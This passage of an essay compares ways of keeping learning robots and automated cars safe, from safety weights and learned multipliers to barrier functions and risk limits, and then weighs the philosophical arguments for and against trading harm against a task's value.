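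Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight. Although neither task involved a robot and both had an easily measured target, the results are good evidence that a step size is much easier to choose than a weight. A poor step size mostly slows the search and doesn't change the problem being solved, as a poor weight does.

### Benchmarks of constrained methods

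Tomilin and colleagues compared several methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs per setting. A robot counted as safe if its harm averaged less than 25 units per run. The table gives the share of tasks in which each method was safe.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% |
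| Learned multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned multiplier with PID control | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| P3O: raises a penalty when over the limit, lowers it when under | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| FOCOPS: solves the constrained problem in small steps | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| CRPO: works only on harm when over the limit, only on reward otherwise | 75% | 62% | 38% |

The same fixed weight led to very different amounts of harm in different tasks. At level 3, a robot that had to push a block caused 418 units of harm per run, while a humanoid robot that had to keep to a speed limit caused only 1.5. This illustrates how badly a weight transfers between tasks, but it isn't a fair test of weights in general, because Tomilin and colleagues tried only a weight of 1, and a designer would normally tune the weight for each task.

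The learned multiplier's perfect score at levels 2 and 3 is also less impressive than it looks, because it sometimes earned little or no reward. In one level 3 task, a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping four feet off the floor. The learned multiplier kept the robot within the limit but earned zero reward. In the block-pushing task at level 3, it earned 5.8, while FOCOPS earned 40.8 and also stayed within the limit. But FOCOPS did far worse with the humanoid, earning 79 to the learned multiplier's 844, and no method was best on every task.

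Some of these differences come from how well the robots learned rather than from how they handled safety. In a level 2 navigation task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73 while keeping harm within the limit, whereas the robot with no safety term earned only 30 and caused four times as much harm. A perfect optimiser could never earn more with a limit than without one, so the unrestricted robot must have been far from its best policy. In the level 1 block-pushing task, changing one ordinary learning setting raised the learned multiplier's reward from 25 to 81, well above the 50 that FOCOPS had earned, with harm still just under the limit.

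Tomilin and colleagues also tested the learned multiplier with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it kept to all three. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The robot presumably first gives up the risks that add least to its reward, so each further cut in harm reduces the reward by more.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, gives less favourable results. Its robots with a speed limit and a learned multiplier caused 98% less harm than unrestricted ones and earned 45% less reward. But in 20 navigation tasks, where obstacles and goals vary more, robots trained with the learned multiplier ended over the limit in six. Those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, fluctuated less around the limit during training but ended over it in 12 of the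 20. In both benchmarks, then, a "constrained" robot has software designed to meet the limit, but it may well fail to do so.

A robot can also finish training within the limit after breaking it for much of that time. In *CRAX*, the humanoid trained with P3O at level 1 ended with 19 units of harm, but its average excess over all of training was more than 25 units, so it had been causing over twice the permitted harm. PID control reduced such excesses in every task where they occurred.

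### Weights that rise as danger approaches

A multiplier takes many rounds to grow from zero to a useful size, and a heavy robot may fall over before then. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) replaces the gradual rule with a direct formula for a four-legged robot that learns to walk. The robot earns reward for forward speed and loses reward for tilting. Its tilt should stay below 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

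At every moment, the penalty gets a share of the payoff equal to

(estimated tilt / limit)²

and forward speed gets the rest. The estimate of the tilt is deliberately high, to allow for the robot's random exploration. Dividing one share by the other gives the safety weight. At half the limit, it is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. At nine-tenths of the limit, it is 0.81/0.19 = 4.3, and at the limit itself speed no longer counts at all. The designer sets only the limit, and the weight moves between zero and infinity within a single stride.

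Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested an adaptive weight in simulation on a 60 kg robot. The robot reached 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 for robots trained with a carefully tuned fixed weight or with CRPO. All three hardly ever tilted too far. The robot with the adaptive weight did so once in 50,000 steps, the one with the fixed weight three times in 25,000, and the one trained with CRPO never in 25,000. Differences that small could easily be chance. A method with a slowly rising multiplier did clearly worse, with tilts of around 20 degrees.

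A well-tuned fixed weight was about as safe as the best constrained methods and safer than a learned multiplier. Its only drawbacks were that it was slower and had to be found by a search. The researchers then trained a real 60 kg robot from scratch five times, for about an hour each, and it never fell. That is a strong result for trial-and-error learning in the real world, though five trials can't rule out an occasional fall. The method did not prevent falls in a simulated one-legged hopper, which is far less stable. It also works only for dangers that the robot can sense in its own body, such as tilt, so it wouldn't keep the robot from walking into somebody.

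### Rare bad runs

A robot that stays within its limit on average can still have occasional runs that are much worse. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) modifies the learning step to make such runs rarer. Before each update, the method finds a slightly altered policy that would do worse than the current one, and computes the update's direction from that policy.

This makes the robot learn slightly more from unusual actions that turn out badly and slightly less from those that turn out well. In a simplified case that Mani and colleagues analyse, their formula makes the update for an action three standard deviations from the robot's usual one about 4% larger after a bad outcome and about 4% smaller after a good one. These figures are for the setting that most often worked best in their tests.

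Mani and colleagues added the method to four existing algorithms and tested it on four tasks with five runs each. It improved safety, reward or both in all of them, and made training about 18% longer in the one case they timed. With two simulated walking robots, the ordinary constrained methods reduced average harm, but only the modified versions consistently reduced harm in the worst runs. They measured the worst runs at the 95th percentile for one robot and at the 80th for the other, because the second robot was still falling at the 95th. The method made bad runs rarer, but the second robot still fell in more than one run in twenty.

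Their results also suggest that a learned multiplier doesn't fully free the designer from choosing a weight, because different starting values for the multiplier led to different trade-offs between reward and harm. If training lasts long enough, the final policy may depend little on the starting value, but the harm done during training can depend on it a great deal.

### Limits on every action

Ramirez and colleagues recommend building a requirement into the system where possible, so that the system can't break it at any stage of training. Shields do this for robots by filtering out unsafe actions and replacing them, but they usually work with a list of separate situations and actions. For continuous movement, engineers often use a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from danger.

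Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall. The barrier function h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5, so the robot is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows the robot to approach the wall at a speed of at most αh, where α is a number the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a robot three metres from the wall has h = 2.5 and may approach at 2.5 metres per second. At one metre it may approach at only 0.5. If the robot always moves at the top permitted speed, h shrinks as

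h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt)

which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. Otherwise h shrinks more slowly. The filter leaves any slower movement alone, so it interferes only when it has to.

The proof assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.1 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and the designer has to subtract this braking distance from h. No barrier function can prevent a collision if a cyclist rides into the robot from behind.

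Engineers can also put a barrier function into the payoff as a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. This gives no guarantee, because the guarantee comes from the power to override the robot, and the robot may trade a penalty against reward like any other term. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tried this on their walking robot. Depending on the version, it reduced the estimated probability of tilting too far from 0.85 to between 0.16 and 0.60, but their tuned fixed penalty on the tilt itself did much better.

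### Ranking instead of adding

A designer can also compare harm and task value in order instead of adding them together. With lexical priority, the robot compares policies by harm first and uses task value only to break ties. A thresholded ordering relaxes this by treating all policies within the threshold as equally safe. With a threshold of 2, the middle and slow routes count as equally safe, so the delivery robot takes the middle one, which has more task value. With strict lexical priority, it takes the slow route.

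A thresholded ordering resembles a fixed limit but differs from it when no policy meets the threshold. Suppose roadworks close the middle and slow routes, leaving only the fast route and the alley, which has an expected harm of 3. A fixed limit of 2 rules out both, so the designer has to specify separately what the robot should do. The thresholded ordering ranks the alley above the fast route because the alley's expected harm is closer to the threshold, so the robot takes the alley.

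Such orderings can be hard to learn, since a small change in estimated harm near the threshold can reverse the robot's preferences. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert compared a thresholded safety objective with a flexible trade-off on a toy problem called BreakableBottles in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. The agent with the flexible trade-off solved it faster, but one toy problem is weak evidence about robots in general.

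Smith and colleagues' trade-off makes penalties grow exponentially with harm, which puts it between a weight and a fixed limit. With a score of this type, the delivery robot can choose the middle route. Subtracting 0.13(e^C − 1) from the task value, where C is the amount of harm, gives 3.0 for the fast route, 4.2 for the middle one and 4 for the slow one. The first two units of harm lower the score by 0.8, and the next two lower it by another 6.1. The designer still has to choose the multiplier, here 0.13, and the middle route scores highest only if that number is between about 0.11 and 0.16. Smith and colleagues regard setting the relative scale of the objectives as a key unsolved problem.

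### The case for keeping a weight

Ramirez and colleagues' most persuasive argument for limits is about accountability. An inspector can test the claim that expected harm is at most 2, and raising the limit to 3 plainly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a weight from 1.5 to 1.4 may relax safety just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. But they recommend limits only for non-negotiable requirements. For a preference with no natural threshold, such as avoiding startling people, they think a weight may be more suitable.

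Some limits are also impossible to meet. If a blind corner gives even the slow route an expected harm of 1, a robot with a limit of 0.5 always exceeds it, and its multiplier rises forever. Eventually task value hardly counts, so a learning robot may settle on a policy that ignores whether the parcel is delivered. A fixed weight would have left it with a sensible policy. But as Ramirez and colleagues observe, the ever-rising multiplier is a useful warning that the limit is unrealistic. A designer who used a fixed weight might never have found that out.

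*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses this warning in a motion planner for self-driving cars. The planner gives each situation its own multiplier. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety, and infinite where the car can no longer meet the limit. The software treats any multiplier above a chosen cutoff as infinite, so the designer can see where the car is failing to meet the limit.

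A robot that met its limit in training may also exceed it in use. The delivery robot's coin toss has an expected harm of 2 only if the fast route causes a harm of 4. If a festival doubles the crowd and the danger, the coin toss has an expected harm of 4. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a weight is no better protection, because a robot trained with one may be just as wrong about new conditions. They are right, but people trust a limit more than a weight, so they may be less prepared when it fails.

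A limit also gives a robot no reason to be safer than the limit requires. Suppose a limit of 2 on expected harm leaves the robot with two routes, one with a task value of 5 and an expected harm of 2, the other with a task value of 4.99 and an expected harm of 0.1. The robot takes the more dangerous route to gain 0.01 in task value. Even a safety weight of 0.01 would make it take the safer one.

### Using both

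That suggests setting a limit on harm and weighting whatever harm remains within it. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp did something similar for self-driving cars in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Their planner estimates the risk each possible path poses to everyone on the road. It sets a maximum acceptable risk and compares paths by a weighted sum of ethical principles, including keeping total risk low and protecting the worst-off person.

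Suppose, with invented numbers, that one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 5 and the passenger to none, while another exposes each of them to a risk of 3. The first path has a lower total risk, 5 compared with 6, but a fixed limit of 4 per person rules it out, so the car takes the second.

A weight could also have led the car to choose the second path. If the car adds m times the worst-off person's risk to the total, the first path scores 5 + 5m and the second 6 + 3m, so the second has the lower score when m is above 0.5. But if the second path put a risk of 3 on each of three people, its total risk would be 9, and m would have to be above 2 for the car to choose it. With the ceiling, the car chooses the second path in both cases without any adjustment.

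The designer of such a planner has to choose a ceiling and a set of weights, and decide what the car should do when every path exceeds the ceiling, as can happen when a child runs into the road. One reasonable rule is to take the path with the least total risk, and another is to take the path that exceeds the ceiling by the least. In the example with three people, a ceiling of 2 would rule out both paths. The first rule would then put all the risk on the cyclist, while the second would spread a larger total over three people.

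## Should harm be traded against the task at all?

A car with a ceiling on risk still weighs harm against other things when the risk is below the ceiling, and some philosophers object to weighing serious harm at all. This dispute, which is much older than self-driving cars, bears on the choice between weighting harm and limiting risk, although neither design matches a moral theory exactly.

### Four moral positions

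Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so for them enough good can justify any harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the book argues for a minimal state that protects only rights to life, liberty, property and contract. Nozick understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022).

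A side constraint works differently from a goal. Someone with the goal of reducing assaults might commit one assault to prevent two others, but a side constraint against assault forbids this. Eric Mack, who defends side constraints in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2010), holds that it is wrong to impose certain sacrifices on people even for the sake of the best outcome.

Side constraints belong to deontology, a family of theories in which duties can make an act wrong even if its results are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* counts categorical bans, such as the one on killing innocent people, among deontology's strengths. But many deontologists allow exceptions. Threshold deontology, which Cook discusses in a thesis at Arizona State University, lifts a constraint once the consequences of respecting it are bad enough. A threshold deontologist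 might forbid killing one person to save five but permit it to save 1,000. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes that even Nozick, in a footnote, comes close to withdrawing his absolutism.

In Huemer's terms, a reason has lexical priority over some good if it outweighs any quantity of that good. An absolute side constraint has this priority, and so does harm avoidance in a robot that compares policies by harm first.

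A robot might be able to achieve something only by injuring a bystander who has not agreed to it. The table rests on the assumption that faster parcel delivery never counts towards the threshold.

| View | To deliver parcels faster | To prevent two similar injuries | To prevent 2,000 similar injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist weighing | Yes, if there are enough parcels | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute side constraint | No | No | No |
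| Threshold deontology, with a threshold of 1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Lexical priority for reducing harm | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the consequentialist would ever trade the injury for faster parcels, but those who reject that trade still disagree about whether to trade one injury for others. The safety weight w affects only the parcels column. If C counts every injury equally, one injury is better than two at any positive weight. A designer who wanted to implement the threshold view would have to count an injury the robot causes as 1,000 times worse than one it fails to prevent.

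### Costs and constraints in a car

Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, connected these theories to the software that steers a car, with costs for consequences and constraints for duties. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the idea. The software chooses the steering, throttle and braking that give the lowest total cost. In their simplest example, the cost is

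a × (squared distances from the planned path) + b × (changes in steering angle)

and raising b makes the car steer more gently but stray further from its path. Choosing the act with the lowest cost is what an act consequentialist recommends, provided that the cost captures everything that matters. Gerdes and Thornton even find a place for virtue ethics in the weights. An automated ambulance, for example, could keep a wider margin around pedestrians to honour the principle of doing no harm.

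They could have penalised collisions a million times more heavily than sharp turns. They advise against this partly because penalties of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme manoeuvres. This approach also hides the simple priority that the car should avoid hitting people however sharply it has to turn. They therefore make avoiding collisions a constraint, so the software considers only paths that miss everyone.

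Traffic laws are different, because human drivers treat many of them as costs. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car whose lane was blocked. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, also blocking the lane. When the boundaries were costs, the car could pass on the left or use the shoulder, and the ban on collisions still kept it out of the way of oncoming traffic.

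When no path satisfies every constraint, the software replaces the constraints with very high costs and looks for the least bad violation. Gerdes and Thornton suggest making collisions with pedestrians and cyclists the most costly, then collisions with vehicles, then collisions with other objects. They acknowledge that this is a hybrid, since the car follows rules until it reaches a dilemma and then compares costs. This gives a strict deontologist little help, because moral theories disagree most about dilemmas.

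The mapping is also limited because a constraint on collisions concerns where the car ends up, whereas a side constraint concerns what someone does to another person. If a lorry pushes a stationary car into a pedestrian, the car violates its constraint, but its designer has wronged nobody. A car that forces a cyclist into a wall without touching them still satisfies the constraint. Gerdes and Thornton mention a similar case, in which a car avoids a crash but makes one unavoidable for others. They think better constraints and communication between cars could prevent this.

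The car's behaviour doesn't show which theory its designer holds either, because a robot with a safety weight above its threshold can behave just as it would under a rule against avoidable harm. Philosophers call a similar technique consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that a ban on killing can be restated as a ranking in which every outcome where the agent has killed is worse than every outcome where the agent has let people die. An agent who maximises by that ranking acts as the ban requires, but for a different reason.

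### The case against weighing

An argument against safety weights needs roughly three premises.

1. A robot that maximises V − wC would seriously harm somebody for a large enough gain in its task.
2. No gain of that kind could justify such a harm to a person who has not agreed to it.
3. Nobody should build a robot that would do something unjustifiable.

Together they imply that nobody should build a robot that maximises V − wC.

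The first premise is false if the gains have a ceiling. If a parcel is never worth more than 10 points and an injury subtracts 1,000,000, no parcel can justify an action that is certain to injure someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same device for moral theories. If saving lives can never add up to more than 100 units of value, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000, then no number of lives saved justifies an action that is certain to kill an innocent person. But saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. So the premise is true of risks even where it is false of certain harm, and a critic has to extend the second premise to risks.

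Nozick supports the second premise by arguing that people lead separate lives. Someone may accept pain at the dentist for their own later benefit, but if a robot breaks a pedestrian's leg to save a thousand customers a minute each, the pedestrian gets nothing in return. Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may well show that a broken leg is hard to outweigh with small benefits to others, but a further argument is needed to show that nothing could outweigh it.

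The premise is very plausible when the harm is a broken leg and the task is delivering a parcel. It is much less plausible for small risks of harm, because almost everyone thinks it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport, even though the trip could kill a pedestrian who gains nothing from it.

The third premise is less harmless than it looks, because accepting it means condemning a robot for what it would do in situations it may never meet. A robot that would run somebody over for a parcel worth ten million points does no damage if no such parcel exists. In practice, though, designers don't know all the situations in advance, and an example about shoplifting shows how this can go wrong.

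### The robot in the shop

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shopper with $50. A trinket on the shelf costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, and there is a penalty of 100 points for getting caught shoplifting. Leaving aside a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket earns 60 − 30 = 30 points. Stealing it earns

60 − 100q

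where q is the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore pays better whenever q is below 0.3. With a penalty of 1,000, it still pays better when q is below 0.03.

Arnold and colleagues criticised a method in which robots infer what to value by watching others. A robot that learned from this shopper would learn to steal. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) credit them with the stronger principle that a robot sent to buy something should never decide to steal it.

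The example slightly understates what weights can do, because its penalty is for getting caught. If the designer deducted P points for the theft itself, any P above 30 would make the robot pay, even in a shop with no staff. But P would have to exceed 500 for a trinket that costs $500. If the robot had lost its money and couldn't buy the $30 trinket, P would have to exceed 60, the trinket's full value. A rule against leaving with unpaid goods works in all these cases without adjustment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues nevertheless enforce their principle with a weight, which they make large enough for the given environment.

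Some people would go further and say that the robot should never even consider stealing. A good reason to leave theft out of the calculation is that one wrong number could make it the best option, and the software can't choose an option it never scores. In a person, considering theft might be a sign of bad character or lead to temptation, but a robot that calculates the payoff of theft and rejects it every time has neither problem.

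A rule can also fail if the robot doesn't recognise what it is doing. Whether leaving with a trinket is theft depends on what happened earlier at the till. Arnold and colleagues give an abstract example in which the right action in the same situation alternates, depending on what came before. The robot can't learn this from a reward based only on the present situation, and it gets the action wrong half the time. In the simulated shop, the solution is to record whether the robot has paid, and this record is as necessary for a penalty as for a rule.

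A sum can also go wrong by leaving out some of the consequences. Gerdes and Thornton repeat an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. If all cars did this, wearing a helmet would make a rider a target. A consequentialist can object to this car too, because its calculation leaves out the effect on whether people wear helmets.

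### The robot that goes to recharge

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) gives a case where the weighted sum is harder to fault. An imaginary hospital robot with a limited battery looks after three patients in separate rooms. One patient needs resuscitation now. The robot has enough power to do this but not to return to the charging station afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later.

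Suppose that each resuscitation saves a life, and that there is a 60% chance that two more patients will need one. If the robot recharges now, it saves 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 lives on average, compared with 1 if it stays. A robot that maximises this average would therefore leave the patient to die. Raising the weight on lives doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both numbers. The designer could count later lives for less, say 80% as much, which brings 1.2 down to 0.96, so the robot would stay. But with three later patients instead of two, the figure would be 1.44 and the robot would leave.

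Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would tell the robot to stay. They add that even those who disagree should not want a robot that turns around and leaves, because patients who saw this would stop trusting it. They conclude that machines need explicit constraints that rule out some decisions in advance.

The argument from trust is about consequences, so a consequentialist could include the loss of trust in the calculation. Baum and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a machine that was a full moral agent and could foresee such effects, but they reasonably point out that present systems are not such agents. Trust could also suffer if two patients died in the evening because the robot had a flat battery, and it isn't obvious which failure the hospital's patients would resent more.

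A side constraint like Nozick's wouldn't keep the robot at the bedside, because leaving somebody to die is not an attack on them. To stay, the robot needs a duty to rescue. But an absolute duty to rescue whoever is nearest would make it save one patient even if that meant losing five later patients who were almost certain to need its help.

### When every movement carries some risk

The strongest objection to absolute rules is that every action carries some risk of breaking them. A delivery robot can tip over, misread a shadow or roll over someone's foot on any trip, so a ban on any chance of injury would rule out every trip, and even a parked robot could trip someone. Huemer points out that if any chance of breaking a promise makes an action absolutely wrong, then every action is wrong, because any action might break a forgotten promise.

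Lexical priority at least lets the robot act, since it can choose the option with the least risk. But the robot would take a ten-hour route instead of a twenty-minute one to reduce the risk of injury from 1 in a billion to 0.9 in a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical".

At the other extreme, a ban could apply only when harm is certain. Such a ban would hardly ever apply, because a robot with imperfect sensors is almost never certain of anything.

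The obvious compromise is a ban above some probability. It is hard to justify 0.1% over 0.2%, but the figure is the smaller problem. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 that acts that are each below the limit can exceed it together. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. Shooting is right if a skier is doing this on purpose and absolutely wrong if the skier is innocent. Let p be the chance that a given skier is innocent. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

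1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose the limit is 5% and p is 4%. The marksman may shoot either skier alone but not both, because shooting both has a 0.08 − 0.0016 = 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

The marksman could reply that only single acts count. Jackson and Smith then suppose that one bullet can kill both skiers. On that view, shooting them with one bullet would be forbidden but shooting them with two would be allowed, which is hard to believe.

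The choice of which unit of action a risk limit applies to matters for robots because software has no natural unit of action. Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes and the robot chooses a new movement ten times a second, which makes 12,000 choices. If the limit allows each choice a 1-in-100,000 risk of injury, the whole delivery could carry a risk of about 11%. Applying the same limit to the whole delivery would make the maximum allowed risk more than ten thousand times lower.

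A fleet raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company has 5,000 robots that each make 20 deliveries a day, with a 1-in-a-million chance of a serious injury on each delivery. Every delivery is well within a limit of 1 in 100,000, but over a year the fleet makes 36.5 million deliveries and seriously injures about 36 people. If the limit applied to the company's whole year, each delivery could carry a risk of only about 1 in 3.65 trillion.

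### Replies to the problem of risk

One reply is to count earlier risks, so that a robot must stop once its total risk reaches the limit. Huemer objects that, in criminal trials, a jury that had already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would then need stronger evidence to convict the next defendant, and different members of one jury might need different standards. In the fleet, a robot would reach its limit on its eleventh delivery, and the company could get round this by sending a new robot that was no safer.

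Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that the limit protects individual people, so it should apply to the risk for each person rather than to the total. In the skier example, the risk of wronging each skier is 4%, so the marksman may shoot both. This fits the idea behind side constraints well, since neither skier has a complaint about the risk to the other.

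The limit works poorly when the same people face many small risks. In a city of a million, the fleet's 36 injuries a year give each resident a risk of about 3.65 in 100,000, which is above the limit even though no single delivery comes near it. If the same fleet caused as many injuries in a city of five million, each resident's risk would be 0.73 in 100,000 and the fleet would be allowed.

Huemer uses a more extreme case, in which a soldier in a just war has three ways to end the war, each of which would save many more lives than it took. Suppose the limit on the risk to any innocent person is 10%.

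| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The individual limit rules out only the first tactic. The self-driving car that capped each person's risk did the same on a smaller scale when it chose a total risk of 9 instead of 5.

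Absolutists can also ignore very small chances of harm, a strategy that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. This lets the delivery robot leave the depot. But if it ignores a 1 in a million chance of injury on every trip, it also ignores all 36 injuries.

Huemer would give up absolute priority and weigh an injury by its probability, as expected harm does. If an injury counts as a loss of 1,000,000 points and a delivery is worth 10, each delivery in the fleet gains 10 points and loses 1 in expected harm. Eleven deliveries gain 110 and lose 11, so they are acceptable together if each is acceptable alone. The paradox disappears because benefits add up along with risks. For someone who rejects weighing, that is also the drawback, because the same calculation makes 36 serious injuries a year acceptable in exchange for parcels.

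The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead judging a risk by whether it is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. The risk to residents who use the robots might meet both conditions. A resident who never orders anything would have grounds to object, however small the risk. Even residents who benefit might disagree about when to judge the system. In advance, each of them could reasonably accept a tiny risk for quick deliveries. Afterwards, 36 people have serious injuries, and each of them has lost far more than anyone else gained in saved time. Philosophers still disagree about which point of view should count.

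### The person walking towards a hole

A robot can also do harm by avoiding all contact with people. Before the helpful, egoistic and aggressive robots, Alan Winfield and colleagues built a small robot that also predicted the results of its actions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a case in which a person is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it may bump into the person to stop them from falling. A safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall 10, where higher is worse.

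A strict rule against contact would therefore lead to 10 points of harm from a fall instead of 4 from a bump. If the robot isn't sure that the person will fall, the expected harm of not intervening is 10p, where p is the chance of a fall, so a bump is better when p is above 40%. Below that, the person has probably seen the hole, and the robot should keep out of the way.

The example is a good objection to a ban on contact, but a weaker one to side constraints. Nozick was mainly concerned with sacrificing one person for others, and here the person bumped is the one who benefits and would almost certainly agree to it. A constraint against harming people for somebody else's benefit would let the robot act. Arnold and Scheutz make the general point in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its purpose.

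Gerdes and Thornton prefer the rigid version for cars. They suggest that a car should only have to avoid causing collisions, not prevent harm in general, because it can recognise a pedestrian much more easily than it can predict an injury. This also means the car never has to sacrifice itself in somebody else's accident. The drawback is that a machine following this rule would let the person fall into the hole.

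Winfield and colleagues tested their robot with other small robots standing in for people. The stand-ins had their own collision avoidance, so the rescuer could turn them away from the hole by approaching them. With one person in danger, the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The result depended on noise, on which person moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both. If the robot had ignored one of them, it would presumably have saved the other nearly every time, as it did in the trials with only one person. The low rescue rate is therefore mostly a failure of planning, and it doesn't count for or against any moral theory. The robot scored its actions with a weighted sum, but a rule to rescue people would not by itself have made it pick one person and stick to that choice either.

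Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield later replaced the sum with a filter that first keeps the actions that are best for humans, then picks the one that is best for the robot. They used software to prove that, in a simplified grid world, the first person never fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. They note that suitable weights could reproduce the filter's choices.

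### Deciding by reasons

Some researchers want robots to decide by moral reasons instead of a total score. Scheutz and Little argue that robots trained on rewards never form principles, so they have none to reason with, trade off or cite to justify what they did. A weighted sum does trade harm against other things, but it doesn't show which principle was overridden or why.

Lisa Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a robot of this kind, built for the bridge world as an alternative to putting a large enough weight on rescues. The robot has rules that derive duties from facts. If somebody is in the water, it has a duty to rescue them, and if somebody is on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them off. When it can't fulfil both duties, a priority between the rules determines which one it fulfils. A shield in the software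 can block movements that would push people, and a separate trained network steers the robot towards those in the water.

The robot learns its rules from a moral judge, which could be a group of the people affected. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this as a rule. A designer using a safety weight would instead increase the weight and retrain the robot. The rule also applies on a new map with a longer bridge, where a weight might be too small.

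Baum and colleagues propose a similar approach for the hospital, in which the robot follows an explicit ranking of principles. If saving the patient ranked above keeping the battery charged, the robot would stay, and it could give that principle as its explanation. A family might still disagree with the ranking, but the explanation would show them which principle to dispute.

Reasons don't remove the problem of risk, however. A rule about people in the water applies only if someone is there, and the robot may be uncertain. If it estimates from camera images a 10% chance that a dark shape is a person, the designer has to choose the probability at which the duty begins, and this choice works like a limit on risk. A simple priority also ignores how many people are affected. If rescuing ranks above not pushing, the robot may push three people off the bridge to reach one, unless another rule forbids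 it. Dargasz discusses as a weakness that her approach neglects consequences and probabilities, and suggests that future work use expected outcomes to set priorities.

Research on automated cars also comes back to using numbers. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that cars should respond to the reasons of the people around them, and that this requires a way to quantify those reasons. Quantified reasons may be easier to explain than a single safety weight, but someone still has to decide how much each reason counts.

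### Disagreements about values and about engineering

Imagining perfect sensors and software that always does what its designer intends helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Hardly anyone would then still argue about the robot in the shop, because consequentialists and deontologists agree that it should pay for the trinket and differ over whether a penalty or a rule would more reliably make it do so. The unstable calculations that Gerdes and Thornton want to avoid are also an engineering problem, and so is the rescuer's failure to stop either person from falling.

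Even if everyone knew exactly how many patients would need help later, people would still disagree about whether the hospital robot should stay with the dying patient or save the larger number. Better software also can't settle whether a car has a duty to prevent accidents it didn't cause, or whether 36 injuries among five million people are more acceptable than 36 among one million.

Engineers can easily settle such questions without noticing. The number of people the robots are allowed to injure depends on whether a limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each movement, each delivery or each resident's year, though the choice may look like a technical detail in a specification. Gerdes and Thornton hope that writing priorities down as costs and constraints will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss them openly. They can do so only if the specification includes the unit as well as the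 number.
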